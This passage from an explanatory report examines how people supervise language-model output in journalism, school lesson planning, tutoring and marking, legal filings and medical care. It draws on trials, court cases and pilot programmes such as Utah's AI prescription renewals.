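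Tracked changes mostly record improvements to the prose, and an editor can improve the sentence around a false quotation many times without asking where the quotation came from. Rosenbaum also believes that AI altered some quotations during the editing. If so, a fact-checker could have approved a quotation in an early draft that was wrong in the printed book. Someone therefore has to compare the quotations with their sources after the last edit.

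None of this shows how common such errors are. A newsroom learns of a false quotation only if somebody checks it, and if a model invented the speaker, there is no real speaker to report the error.

### Minutes per story

Berlingske's rule that a journalist must rework what a model produces works only if the journalist has time to do so. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that one writer at Quartz, a business news site, produces nearly all of its daily web articles, apparently with a lot of help from AI, and that most of these articles are rewrites of material from elsewhere. At least 52 articles appeared under this writer's name on 8 October 2026.

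An eight-hour day has 480 minutes, which leaves 9.2 minutes for each of 52 stories. Waugh puts the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 words a story. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading the finished story once takes 1.6 minutes, and reading an original article of, say, 600 words takes another 2.5. That leaves about five minutes to choose the story, run the model, correct the draft and check the names and figures. The writer might work longer hours or prepare some articles in advance, but even a twelve-hour day would allow only 14 minutes a story, and few people could phone a source and wait for an answer in that time.

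The writer's subjects include the best dog breeds for children and stock market moves. Five minutes of checking may be enough for an article on dog breeds, but a wrong figure in a stock market article could cost a reader money. Waugh suggests that Quartz is favouring its newsletters, which appear to contain original journalism. A reader who trusts Quartz because of the newsletters can't tell from the Quartz name how much checking a web article has had.

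If a proper check took half an hour, checking 52 stories would take 26 hours, more than three people could do in an eight-hour day. A newsroom that wants such checks must pay for them or publish less. Scroll, an Indian news site, limits how much AI-assisted output it expects its staff to review. Its head of AI, Sannuta Raghu, told the Reuters Institute that checking such text closely was causing fatigue.

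### What the remedies can catch

A newsroom could refuse to publish any quotation without a link to the recording, transcript or document it came from. Software can do much of the checking by searching the source for the quoted words and sending any that don't match to an editor. At Berlingske, this would have caught the quotations from invented experts, because there was no recording to link to, and the quotation from the council's report, because its words differed from the original.

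Tracing citations takes less time than it might seem. Rosenbaum's book has more than 400, and checking 400 at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours. That is less than two working weeks, and the editing lasted 15 months. A daily newspaper has less time, but each story has far fewer quotations.

The test can't detect a genuine quotation that is misleading out of context, or a false claim that isn't in quotation marks. At Scroll, Raghu has introduced the News Atom, a system that labels each sentence with its origin, attribution and editorial context. That should let an editor trace paraphrases too. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, is exploring whether the system could become a common one.

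Some newsrooms put more weight on a named person who answers for the text. Bloomberg holds its journalists responsible for every word they publish. This gives people a reason to check, but no guidance on where to look. Rosenbaum had his name on the cover and accepts that he should have caught the errors. The name can also be false. Tobitt reports that the Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column by an author who didn't exist, and suspected nothing until it received an invoice under a different name. An editor who takes work from a stranger should probably speak to them on a video call first.

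Labels tell readers how a newsroom made a story but don't correct anything in it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Most newsrooms could claim that exemption. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who leads responsible AI at Czech Television and worked on the EU's code of practice for labelling, doubts that the exemption will work well in practice. She points out that a journalist can easily skip the citations and end up with an almost finished article. A reader who sees no label can't tell how long the reviewer spent on the text.

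Sahan Journal, a non-profit newsroom in Minnesota, told CJR that its readers tend to react worse to a bare mention of AI than to an explanation of how and why the newsroom used it. Unlike "made with AI", a label such as "A model translated this article and a Spanish-speaking editor checked it" gives readers some idea of what could have gone wrong.

A complete ban avoids the question of how much reworking is enough. The A.V. Club's *AI Policy* bans editorial content written by generative AI, though staff at the American culture site may use spelling and grammar checkers. Such a ban is hard to enforce because editors can't reliably tell from a finished article whether a model wrote it. The Washington Sun also bans AI in writing and editing. In December 2026 it announced that it had found recent stories that broke the ban, and had taken some down and removed suspected AI text from others, as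 Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026) reports.

A newsroom that enforces a ban can also lose good work. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, which broke its policy regardless of whether the articles were accurate. Professional codes are less strict than such bans. The Society of Professional Journalists in the United States is revising its code of ethics for the first time in 12 years, and *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) gives the rapid emergence of AI as the first reason. Because the code is voluntary, it can guide editors who want to supervise a model well, but it can't compel anyone to do so.

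Tracing seems the best of these remedies for quotations because it checks the words and doesn't rely on the good faith of whoever submitted them. It also works whether the error came from a model, a tired reporter or a dishonest one.

### The case for wider use

Strict rules on using models have a drawback when the alternative is no coverage at all. Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards and AI practices at Axios, points out that too few reporters cover city councils and school boards. She would like AI to transcribe and summarise their meetings, so that reporters can see whether anything important happened and then make the calls themselves. If the summaries missed one important decision in five, they would be a poor substitute for a reporter in the room, but they would still alert somebody to the other four when no reporter would have gone.

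The Associated Press (AP) already uses models to monitor federal data and search its video archive. *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* presents these tools as practical successes. AP tests such tools internally before it offers them to anyone else. The same article reports that most AI experiments in news lose money, so a small newsroom may not be able to afford even a useful tool.

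A newsroom can sometimes let a model answer readers directly if it controls the model's sources. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation that serves Spanish speakers in the United States, has a chatbot, Chat Migrante, which uses selected official sources and the organisation's own journalism. Factchequeado evaluates the chatbot every two weeks and negotiated regular automatic tests with the supplier. This supervision is much more like checking a sample of a refund agent's decisions than editing a story. The approach suits questions with a settled answer in an official document better than questions about breaking news, such as an earthquake that morning.

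The Swedish daily Aftonbladet has the largest deployment. Martin Schori, formerly its director of AI, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions and that no reader had emailed about it. He takes this to mean that people use it because it works. He may well be right, but a reader who gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to write in. Aftonbladet would learn far more about the chatbot's accuracy by having an editor check 300 randomly chosen answers against their sources than it can from the lack of emails.

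## Supervision in teaching

Pupils use language models to learn about things they don't yet understand, so someone else usually has to notice the models' mistakes. Whether a teacher can do this depends on what the model is used for. When a model helps to prepare a lesson, the teacher reads its output before any pupil does. When a model tutors, the pupil may be the only person who reads its output. When a model marks an exam, the pupil may see only the score.

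### Preparing lessons

Suppose a model drafts a science worksheet containing the false claim that sound travels faster in air than in water. If the teacher misses the error, thirty pupils may learn it, and nobody may notice until some of them get a test question wrong. But the teacher can check the worksheet against a textbook before the lesson and correct a mistake in front of the whole class afterwards, which makes lesson preparation easier to supervise than tutoring or marking.

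The Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter* reports a trial with 464 primary teachers in 108 schools in autumn 2025. Teachers encouraged to use Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, spent two and a half hours a week preparing lessons, 49 minutes less than the comparison group, who could use any AI tool except Aila. Use of Aila fell over the trial's ten weeks, as use of ChatGPT had in an earlier trial.

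New teachers and those less sure of their subject were more likely to save time, but they are probably less likely to spot a false statement in a plan. A school could ask a colleague who knows the subject to read their plans, although spending five minutes on each of five science lesson plans would use up half the time saved.

### Three ways to tutor with a model

Tutor CoPilot, developed at Stanford University, suggests replies to human tutors during online chats but never writes to the pupil. A tutor who wants help presses a button, sees three suggestions, and can edit or ignore them. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) studied 783 tutors who taught maths to children in a southern US school district, and gave the tool to about half of them, chosen at random.

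*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a trial of a model that drafted every message. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each draft before the pupil saw it. When pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools got a question wrong, some received a pre-written hint and others chatted with either a human tutor alone or the supervised model. The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports a larger trial by Eedi and Google DeepMind, which ran from April to July 2026 and also had a person approve the model's messages.

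In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) let pupils use GPT-4 with nobody checking its messages. The study took place in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes used an ordinary chat version, some used a version with safeguards that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

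| Trial | Who reads the model's text first | Pupils | Result during or soon after the help | Result on a later or broader test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Tutor, who chooses what to use | 1,013 | 66% passed the end-of-lesson test, 62% without the tool | No significant gain |
| LearnLM and Eedi, 2025 | Tutor, who approves each message | 165 | 66% got the first question on the next topic right, 61% with a human tutor, 56% with written hints | Not measured |
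| Eedi and DeepMind, 2026 | Tutor, who approves each message | 1,179 | 56–58% got a similar question right after AI or human tutoring, 43% after standard help | No gain |
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary version | Pupil | Nearly 1,000 in the whole trial | Practice scores 48% higher than without AI | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, version with safeguards | Pupil | As above | Practice scores 127% higher | About the same as without AI |

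Tutor CoPilot helped pupils of lower-rated tutors most, raising their pass rate from 56 to 65 percent. Tutors said they simplified some suggestions because they were too advanced for the children. A tool that gives teachers broader advice may have the opposite effect. In their November 2026 review of 52 studies of AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial in which a general teaching-support chatbot lowered achievement among pupils of lower-performing teachers. They suggest that the tools differed in their outputs and in the expertise a teacher needed to judge them.

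In the 2025 trial, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better on the next topic with the supervised model than with a human tutor. The true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better, and the larger trial found the two about equal. Both trials therefore support the claim that a supervised model tutors about as well as a person over a chat window, but they don't show how well it would do unsupervised.

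### Accurate messages and what pupils learn

The 2025 trial found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, about 0.1 percent. In one, the model replied as if a pupil had answered "certain" when the pupil had answered "impossible". The real number may be higher, because the tutors who later looked for errors reviewed only the 926 edited or rewritten drafts. They would have missed any error in a message that a tutor approved unchanged during a lesson.

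The tutors edited drafts mostly to change the pace or tone, rather than to correct facts. Pace accounted for 44 percent of edits, typically because the model kept asking a pupil to explain an answer after the pupil had understood it and wanted to move on. Tone accounted for another 20 percent. A tutor who checked only the facts would have let most of these messages through, and some pupils would have lost interest.

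The Turkish trial shows a more serious problem, which arises even when the model's answers are correct. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils used the ordinary version as a crutch. Copying a correct answer without thought gets a pupil through the exercise but teaches very little. A teacher looking at the practice scores would probably have been pleased by the 48 percent improvement, because the harm appeared only when the pupils sat an exam without the model. The version with safeguards largely removed the harm and improved practice scores by 127 percent, but it produced no gain in the exam.

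The 2026 trial had a milder version of the same gap. Tutoring helped pupils answer the next similar question, but after ten weeks pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those without tutoring on Star Maths, a standardised test. Pupils with human tutors scored slightly lower, probably because they had covered less material. Eedi's *Launched* had announced a trial with 1,525 pupils, but only 916 sat the test both before and after, so the result is less certain than the size of the trial suggests. Girls with either kind of tutor tended to do slightly better than other girls, while tutoring may have lowered boys' scores.

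Studies still disagree on whether AI tutors are as effective as human tutors. In December 2026 Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* described AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring on material for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. It counted gains as equivalent if they differed by less than 0.25 standard deviations. That margin is generous, because a gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average student past another tenth or so of their class.

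A school that wants to know whether a tutoring model works should test pupils without it some weeks after they have used it. Reading the chats can reveal wrong facts and bored pupils, but it can't show what a pupil will remember.

### Marking

If a model marks a practice essay too harshly, the pupil may waste an evening revising the wrong thing. The teacher will see the pupil's next essay, and the pupil can ask about the mark. A wrong mark in a final exam can lose someone a college place, and often nobody notices it unless the pupil or school asks for a second marking.

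Human markers disagree too, so a model's marks need comparing with the difference between two people. Researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D/R

D is the average squared difference between two markers' marks for the same answer. R is what that average would be if someone shuffled one marker's marks at random among the pupils. Identical marks give a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, one disagreement of four marks counts as much as sixteen disagreements of one mark.

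*LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026) tested language models as markers on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. The models received the question, the mark scheme and a one-line instruction.

| Subject | Best model and an examiner (κ) | Two examiners (κ) |
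| --- | --- | --- |
| English language | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with examiners better than they agree with each other if its marks tend towards the middle of theirs. Suppose one examiner gives an essay 18 marks and another gives it 22. A model that gives it 20 is two marks from each, while they are four marks apart. That tendency is useful in a marker, but the closer agreement doesn't prove that 20 is the right mark, since both examiners could be too generous.

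Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, which sells AI tutoring and wrote the mock exams. The table also shows the best model in each subject, and the English result rests on only eight questions. Some models consistently marked essays low, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. An exam board that used one harsh model for every pupil could lower the grade boundaries to compensate. If it used the model for half of the pupils and human markers for the rest, the pupils marked by the model would lose marks for no reason.

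Other studies of marking are less encouraging. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) had each model mark the same university essays three times, and found that a model's three sets of marks agreed only weakly, with scores between 0 and 0.42 on a scale that runs to 1. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement with human markers is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. A school therefore can't rely on an agreement score from someone else's exam, and should compare the model with its own teachers on its own pupils' work.

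A model can have a good local kappa and still be unfair to a small group of pupils. Suppose 1,000 pupils write an essay worth 40 marks, the marks have a standard deviation of 8, and the model's kappa with a teacher is 0.75. If the model then took three extra marks off 50 pupils who are still learning English, kappa would fall by less than 0.01 and the average mark by 0.15. Yet losing three marks could lower each of those 50 pupils by a grade. Fox and colleagues report how harsh each model is overall, but not how it treats different groups of pupils. To find such a bias, a school has to compare the model's marks with a teacher's separately for each group. If a teacher marked all 50 essays, the school could measure the average gap to within about 1.6 marks.

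### What official guidance requires

Guidance in England treats practice work differently from grades. In June 2025 the Department for Education told teachers that they could use AI to help mark low-stakes work such as quizzes and homework, as long as they checked the results. Under its policy on generative AI, the person who produces a document and their organisation are professionally responsible for the quality of the final version, so a teacher who hands out the worksheet about sound is responsible for it even if a language model drafted it.

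Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, stated in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of pupils' work would not comply with its rules. An exam board may use a model to check its examiners, but a person has to judge the work. UNESCO's 2023 guidance, which is not binding, recommends a minimum age of 13 for using AI tools in the classroom and asks schools to check that a tool is suitable for teaching before they adopt it. (European Union law separately treats software that grades pupils as a high-risk use.)

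Ofqual's rule stops a model from setting a grade on its own, but an examiner could still approve its marks out of habit. It would be safer for the examiner to mark each script before seeing the model's mark. A senior examiner could then review any script where the two marks differ widely.

### Whether a teacher in charge is enough

Guidance that relies on a teacher's checks assumes that the teacher has time to make them. After the 2025 trial, Eedi and Google ran a small simulation to see how many chats a tutor could handle at once. Tutors managed an average of 2.3 alone and 3.5 when the model drafted messages. A class of thirty pupils who all needed help at once would therefore need eight or nine tutors to approve the model's messages.

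A single teacher could not approve every message for a whole class. A supervised chat in the trial typically had about eight turns, and in the simulation it lasted about five minutes. If only ten pupils were chatting at once, the teacher would have to approve about sixteen messages a minute, with less than four seconds for each and no time to teach the other twenty pupils. Bibi Groot of Eedi told The 74 that keeping expert tutors in the loop is "not a scalable solution". In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the model writes to them directly and people step in only if a conversation goes wrong.

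A teacher who uses a model to mark essays may not have time to check its marks properly. A teacher with five classes of thirty has 150 essays to mark, which takes 25 hours at ten minutes each. Approving a model's marks at one minute each takes two and a half hours, but a minute is barely enough to read the essay, and the model's mark may anchor the teacher's. In the same two and a half hours, the teacher could mark fifteen randomly chosen essays without seeing the model's marks, then compare the two. This would reveal if the model was five marks too harsh on average, but probably not if it was two marks too harsh. Four teachers who pooled their samples would have sixty essays and a much better chance of detecting the smaller error.

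Teachers may have more influence before pupils start using a model than while they are using it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a trial with 7,200 students, in which instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. Their students did better in supervised, in-person exams. The instructors decided in advance what the tools would and wouldn't do, so nobody had to approve each message. This doesn't guarantee success. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an AI assistant that made college students less engaged and lowered their grades. Instructors can check whether a tool is harming learning by setting an exam without AI.

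### Pupils who have no tutor

Strict supervision also limits the help pupils get, because most schools can't afford a tutor for everyone. In the 2025 simulation, a supervised chat cost about 86p, nearly all of it for the tutor's time and less than half a penny for the model. If each of a school's 1,000 pupils had one chat a week for 39 weeks, the school would spend about £33,600 a year with tutor approval and £144 without it, excluding the platform and other costs. A school that insists on approval may therefore give most of its pupils a written hint instead of a chat.

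The Eedi trials give a rough estimate of what those pupils would lose. Of 1,000 pupils who got a question wrong, about 430 would solve the next similar one after standard help and about 570 after tutoring. At the error rate found in 2025, about 11 of the 1,000 would receive a message with a factual error. Even if the true rate were five times higher, about 55 would see an error, while about 140 more would solve the next question. This assumes that the model tutors as well without a person correcting its pace and tone, which Eedi's new trial should help to test. It also counts only the next question, and the tutored pupils did no better on the standardised test.

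The case for access is stronger where pupils have little other help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial with 759 secondary pupils in Nigeria. Those who practised English with a chatbot scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and 0.21 higher on the school's regular exam. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports Google's trial with 1,763 pupils in 12 schools. Teachers planned the lessons and walked around the room while pupils worked with Gemini, but nobody approved its messages. After eight weeks, the pupils using Gemini were 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the control group in maths.

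Pupils who were already strong in maths gained most in Sierra Leone, so wider access may not help those furthest behind. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the British government plans to provide AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils, while researchers warn that the evidence for them is lacking. Those pupils would be worse off if a weak AI tutor replaced a human one. The risk is much smaller if they would otherwise have no tutor, provided the school tests them without the model and stops using it if they fall behind.

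Refusing to provide a tutoring model doesn't keep pupils away from AI either, since many can open an ordinary chatbot at home. Walker and colleagues describe a study of a maths platform used in American schools and colleges. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, and they did relatively worse on the kind they could paste in supervised tests. A school that bans a tutor with safeguards over occasional errors may leave its pupils with the sort of chatbot that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

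## Supervision in law, medicine and consulting

A lawyer signs papers for a court, a doctor signs prescriptions, and a consulting firm puts its name on the reports it sells. Judges, patients and clients rely on those names, partly because checking the work themselves would be slow or require expertise they lack. These professions had duties to check work long before language models could draft it, and those duties have changed little since. The duties work best when someone other than the author has a reason to look for mistakes.

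### What a lawyer's signature promises

Legal arguments rely heavily on earlier decisions, which judges often have to follow, so an invented decision could change who wins. In American federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats a lawyer's signature on a filing as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the law supports the argument. The rule is much older than language models but covers their use adequately, because the lawyer who signs is responsible for every case cited in the filing, including any that a model supplied.

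Several lawyers often work on one filing, so judges also have to decide who was at fault. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming, a lawyer used the firm's own AI tool to add authorities to a motion, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited didn't exist. The judge fined that lawyer $3,000 and removed them from the case. The judge also fined two other lawyers $1,000 each for signing the motion without checking it. One was local counsel, a lawyer based in the state who works alongside a team from elsewhere. Local counsel sometimes do little more than sign, but by signing they still vouch for the filing.

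Other courts have divided the blame differently. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), one lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to filings in an Alabama prison case. The judge removed three lawyers from the case, including the partner in charge of the team, but did not punish the firm, which had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California case, a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline, and lawyers at a second firm turned it into a brief without knowing how it had been made. The two firms had to pay about $31,000 between them, and the individual lawyers paid nothing. That seems fair, since the error got through at the handover, when either firm could have checked the citations and neither did.

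English judges have also looked beyond the person who signs. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered the case of a solicitor who had relied on the client's research, in which 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist. The court warned that written guidance was not enough and expected the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

### Counting invented authorities

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It generally includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody had relied on such material. Vaquill (2026), a legal software vendor, counted 2,184 decisions in the database on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68 percent) were American. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*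 (Robert, 2026). The database covers the United States better because court records there are easier to search, so the American share is probably too high.

Many of these cases don't involve lawyers. In a copy of the database from early 2026, the 50 most recent decisions concerned 30 people representing themselves, 18 lawyers, a prosecutor and a judge, although the proportions may have changed since. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found that most of the American lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms. They may take more risks, or they may have no colleague to check their citations.

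The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. But part of it may disappear as more decisions come to light. The database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were older decisions.

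None of these figures is an error rate, because a case enters the database only if somebody notices the problem and a judge writes about it. Nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed errors. Sobel, Liu and Park tried to measure the problem directly by searching millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 for citations that don't match a real case. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) reprints their abstract, which reports no spike in invalid citations. One reason they give is that people often get citations wrong too. If lawyers have always mistyped volume and page numbers, a few thousand invented citations would be hard to detect among the typing errors.

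Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Judges may still find them more of a burden than one would expect from the totals. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports complaints that the issue distracts judges from the merits of their cases.

### Real cases with false contents

An invented case is easy to catch because a search for it finds nothing. A false quotation from a real case is harder to catch, because the search finds the case and the checker has to look for the words in the decision. A false account of what the court decided is the hardest to catch, because searching for particular words won't expose it and the checker has to read enough of the decision to understand it.

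*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's business court, shows how errors that are harder to detect can survive a correction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the defendants complained in January that a brief contained made-up quotations and legal rules. The next day, the other side's lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. The lawyer had removed the quotation marks, which marked the errors a word search would catch, but the new version still described the cases falsely.

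A corrected brief can contain new fabrications. Masnick, in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them. In *Lacey* the replacement brief also had errors. A lawyer who has just learned that a model invented a case should probably make the correction by hand, working from the decisions themselves.

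The database contains few examples of false quotations or descriptions on their own. Of the 50 decisions from January 2026, 23 involved at least one of these errors, and in 20 of those the filing also included something that didn't exist. Judges may read a filing more closely once they find an invented case, and give filings without one less scrutiny. This seems more likely than that models rarely make the subtler mistakes alone. If models now invent fewer cases, as Charlotin believes, the remaining errors could be harder to notice even though there are fewer of them.

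Specialist research tools retrieve real decisions before the model writes, which was supposed to solve this. Magesh and colleagues tested several in 2024 and found error rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the source it cited didn't support it. Retrieval does little to prevent the second fault, because the case is real and only the claim about it is wrong.

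Those figures are now old. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published a comparison of three legal research products, ChatGPT and practising lawyers on American legal questions. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers 69 percent. The comparison did not include the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that Magesh and colleagues had tested, so the two studies don't show how much those tools have improved. The AI products' higher average doesn't remove the duty to check their answers, since they still missed roughly a quarter of the available marks.

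### Rules that make lawyers check

Most courts respond mildly to a first offence. Only four of the 50 January decisions led to a fine or an order to pay costs, and many ended with a warning. Some judges instead set requirements that made it harder to repeat the mistake. A court in Georgia ordered a lawyer to take six hours of training and to attach to every later filing a sworn statement that they had personally checked every citation and quotation. A court in Montana told a man representing himself to file a paper copy of every authority he cited.

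The Montana order is the stricter of the two about invented cases, because a litigant would have to forge a nonexistent decision to print it. It is weaker on false descriptions, because a litigant can print a case without reading it. A court could address both problems by asking for the passage that supports each claim, marked on the page. The judge or the opponent could then read a paragraph instead of a whole decision.

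Some courts have turned such orders into general rules. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 rule change in one American state that requires filings to include a verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This adds little to what lawyers already promised by signing. Having to make a specific statement may make the duty to check harder to forget, but it doesn't stop a lawyer from signing without reading.

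Software can help with the first pass of checking citations. Charlotin has built a reference checker called PelAIkan. In one Kansas case, it found at least two invented citations in a brief that the court hadn't checked for them. As in newsrooms, a person still has to judge whether the source supports the claim.

### A model that warns the clinician

In the legal examples a person checks the model's work, but at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, a model checks the clinician's. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes a tool called AI Consult that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and comments only when it finds a likely error.

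Penda had tried two other designs. The first gave reminders from fixed decision trees, which couldn't handle the variety of cases its clinicians see. The second used a language model but gave feedback only when a clinician asked, so it missed cases in which a clinician was wrong and didn't suspect it.

The version in the study ran automatically, but the clinician still made every decision. As the clinician recorded symptoms, a diagnosis and a treatment, GPT-4o compared the entries with good practice and returned a coloured signal. Green meant no concern, and yellow meant the clinician might want to read a comment. Red marked a possible danger, and the clinician had to read the comment before going on.

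The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics and compared clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors rated the records of a sample of visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Penda estimated that using the tool everywhere would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in about 29,000.

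It is less clear that the tool helped patients recover. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. But most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so a benefit to a few would be hard to detect from these figures. The raters also worked from written notes, so the tool could have made care look better than it was by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes.

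Clinicians also had to get used to the warnings, and early on they often finished a visit with a red signal unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they were doing, and the share of red signals left unresolved fell by roughly half, to about 20 percent. Without that effort, a company using the same software might have concluded that it didn't work.

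This design avoids some of the problems described earlier. The clinician forms a view before seeing the model's output, which reduces the risk of anchoring, and the model interrupts only when it flags a possible error. If the model misses an error, the patient gets the care they would have had anyway. A false alarm can still do harm by persuading a clinician to change a correct decision. But the clinician still does all the original work, so the tool improves care without making it much cheaper.

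### A model that renews prescriptions

Utah wanted the saving too, and in January 2026 it allowed a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI, which the law had reserved for licensed professionals. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. The patient proves who they are and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The software compares this with a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and any change in the patient's health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or supply controlled substances.

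The agreement widens the model's authority in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any stage.

Accounts of the plan differ on how many renewals must be reviewed. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review 250 renewals in each class of drug. The approved list has at least nine classes, from painkillers to heart medicines, so doctors would review at least 2,250 renewals. If the requirement is instead 250 patients in total, and one in twenty takes a blood thinner, doctors would review only about a dozen renewals of blood thinners, which are among the riskiest drugs on the list, before the next phase began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's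 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will sample 10 percent of renewals, but the agreement requires all of them to be reviewed.

The state published results from the first five months in May. The percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
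| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor would approve without more information | 22 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| Passed to a doctor | Doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97 percent. The higher figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected. Second doctors would probably have objected to some of the other 655 too. A fairer comparison is with how often two doctors agree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

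Even so, agreement is a weak measure of safety. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each request from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a stomach ulcer, the doctor wouldn't see one in the record, and both would approve a blood thinner that could cause dangerous bleeding. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, says in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) that patients' medical histories have often changed when he sees them after six months. The American College of Physicians (2026) also argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe. In a better test, a doctor would interview some of the patients without seeing the AI's notes.

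The numbers are also too small to rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 seriously injured somebody, the chance of seeing at least one such case would be 22 percent among the first 250 patients and 71 percent among the first 1,250. By the final phase, doctors who sampled 5 to 10 percent of renewals would see one or two of the 22 doubtful ones in the table. Sampling at that level may be enough to detect a change in the overall rate, but it would protect few individual patients.

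The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before moving to the next phase, including the rate of agreement with doctors, but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter terms for a later pilot with another company, Legion, in which doctors must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures of 91 and 97 percent would both fall short. A pass mark chosen in advance is useful because both the company and the state office that approved the pilot have reasons to want it to succeed.

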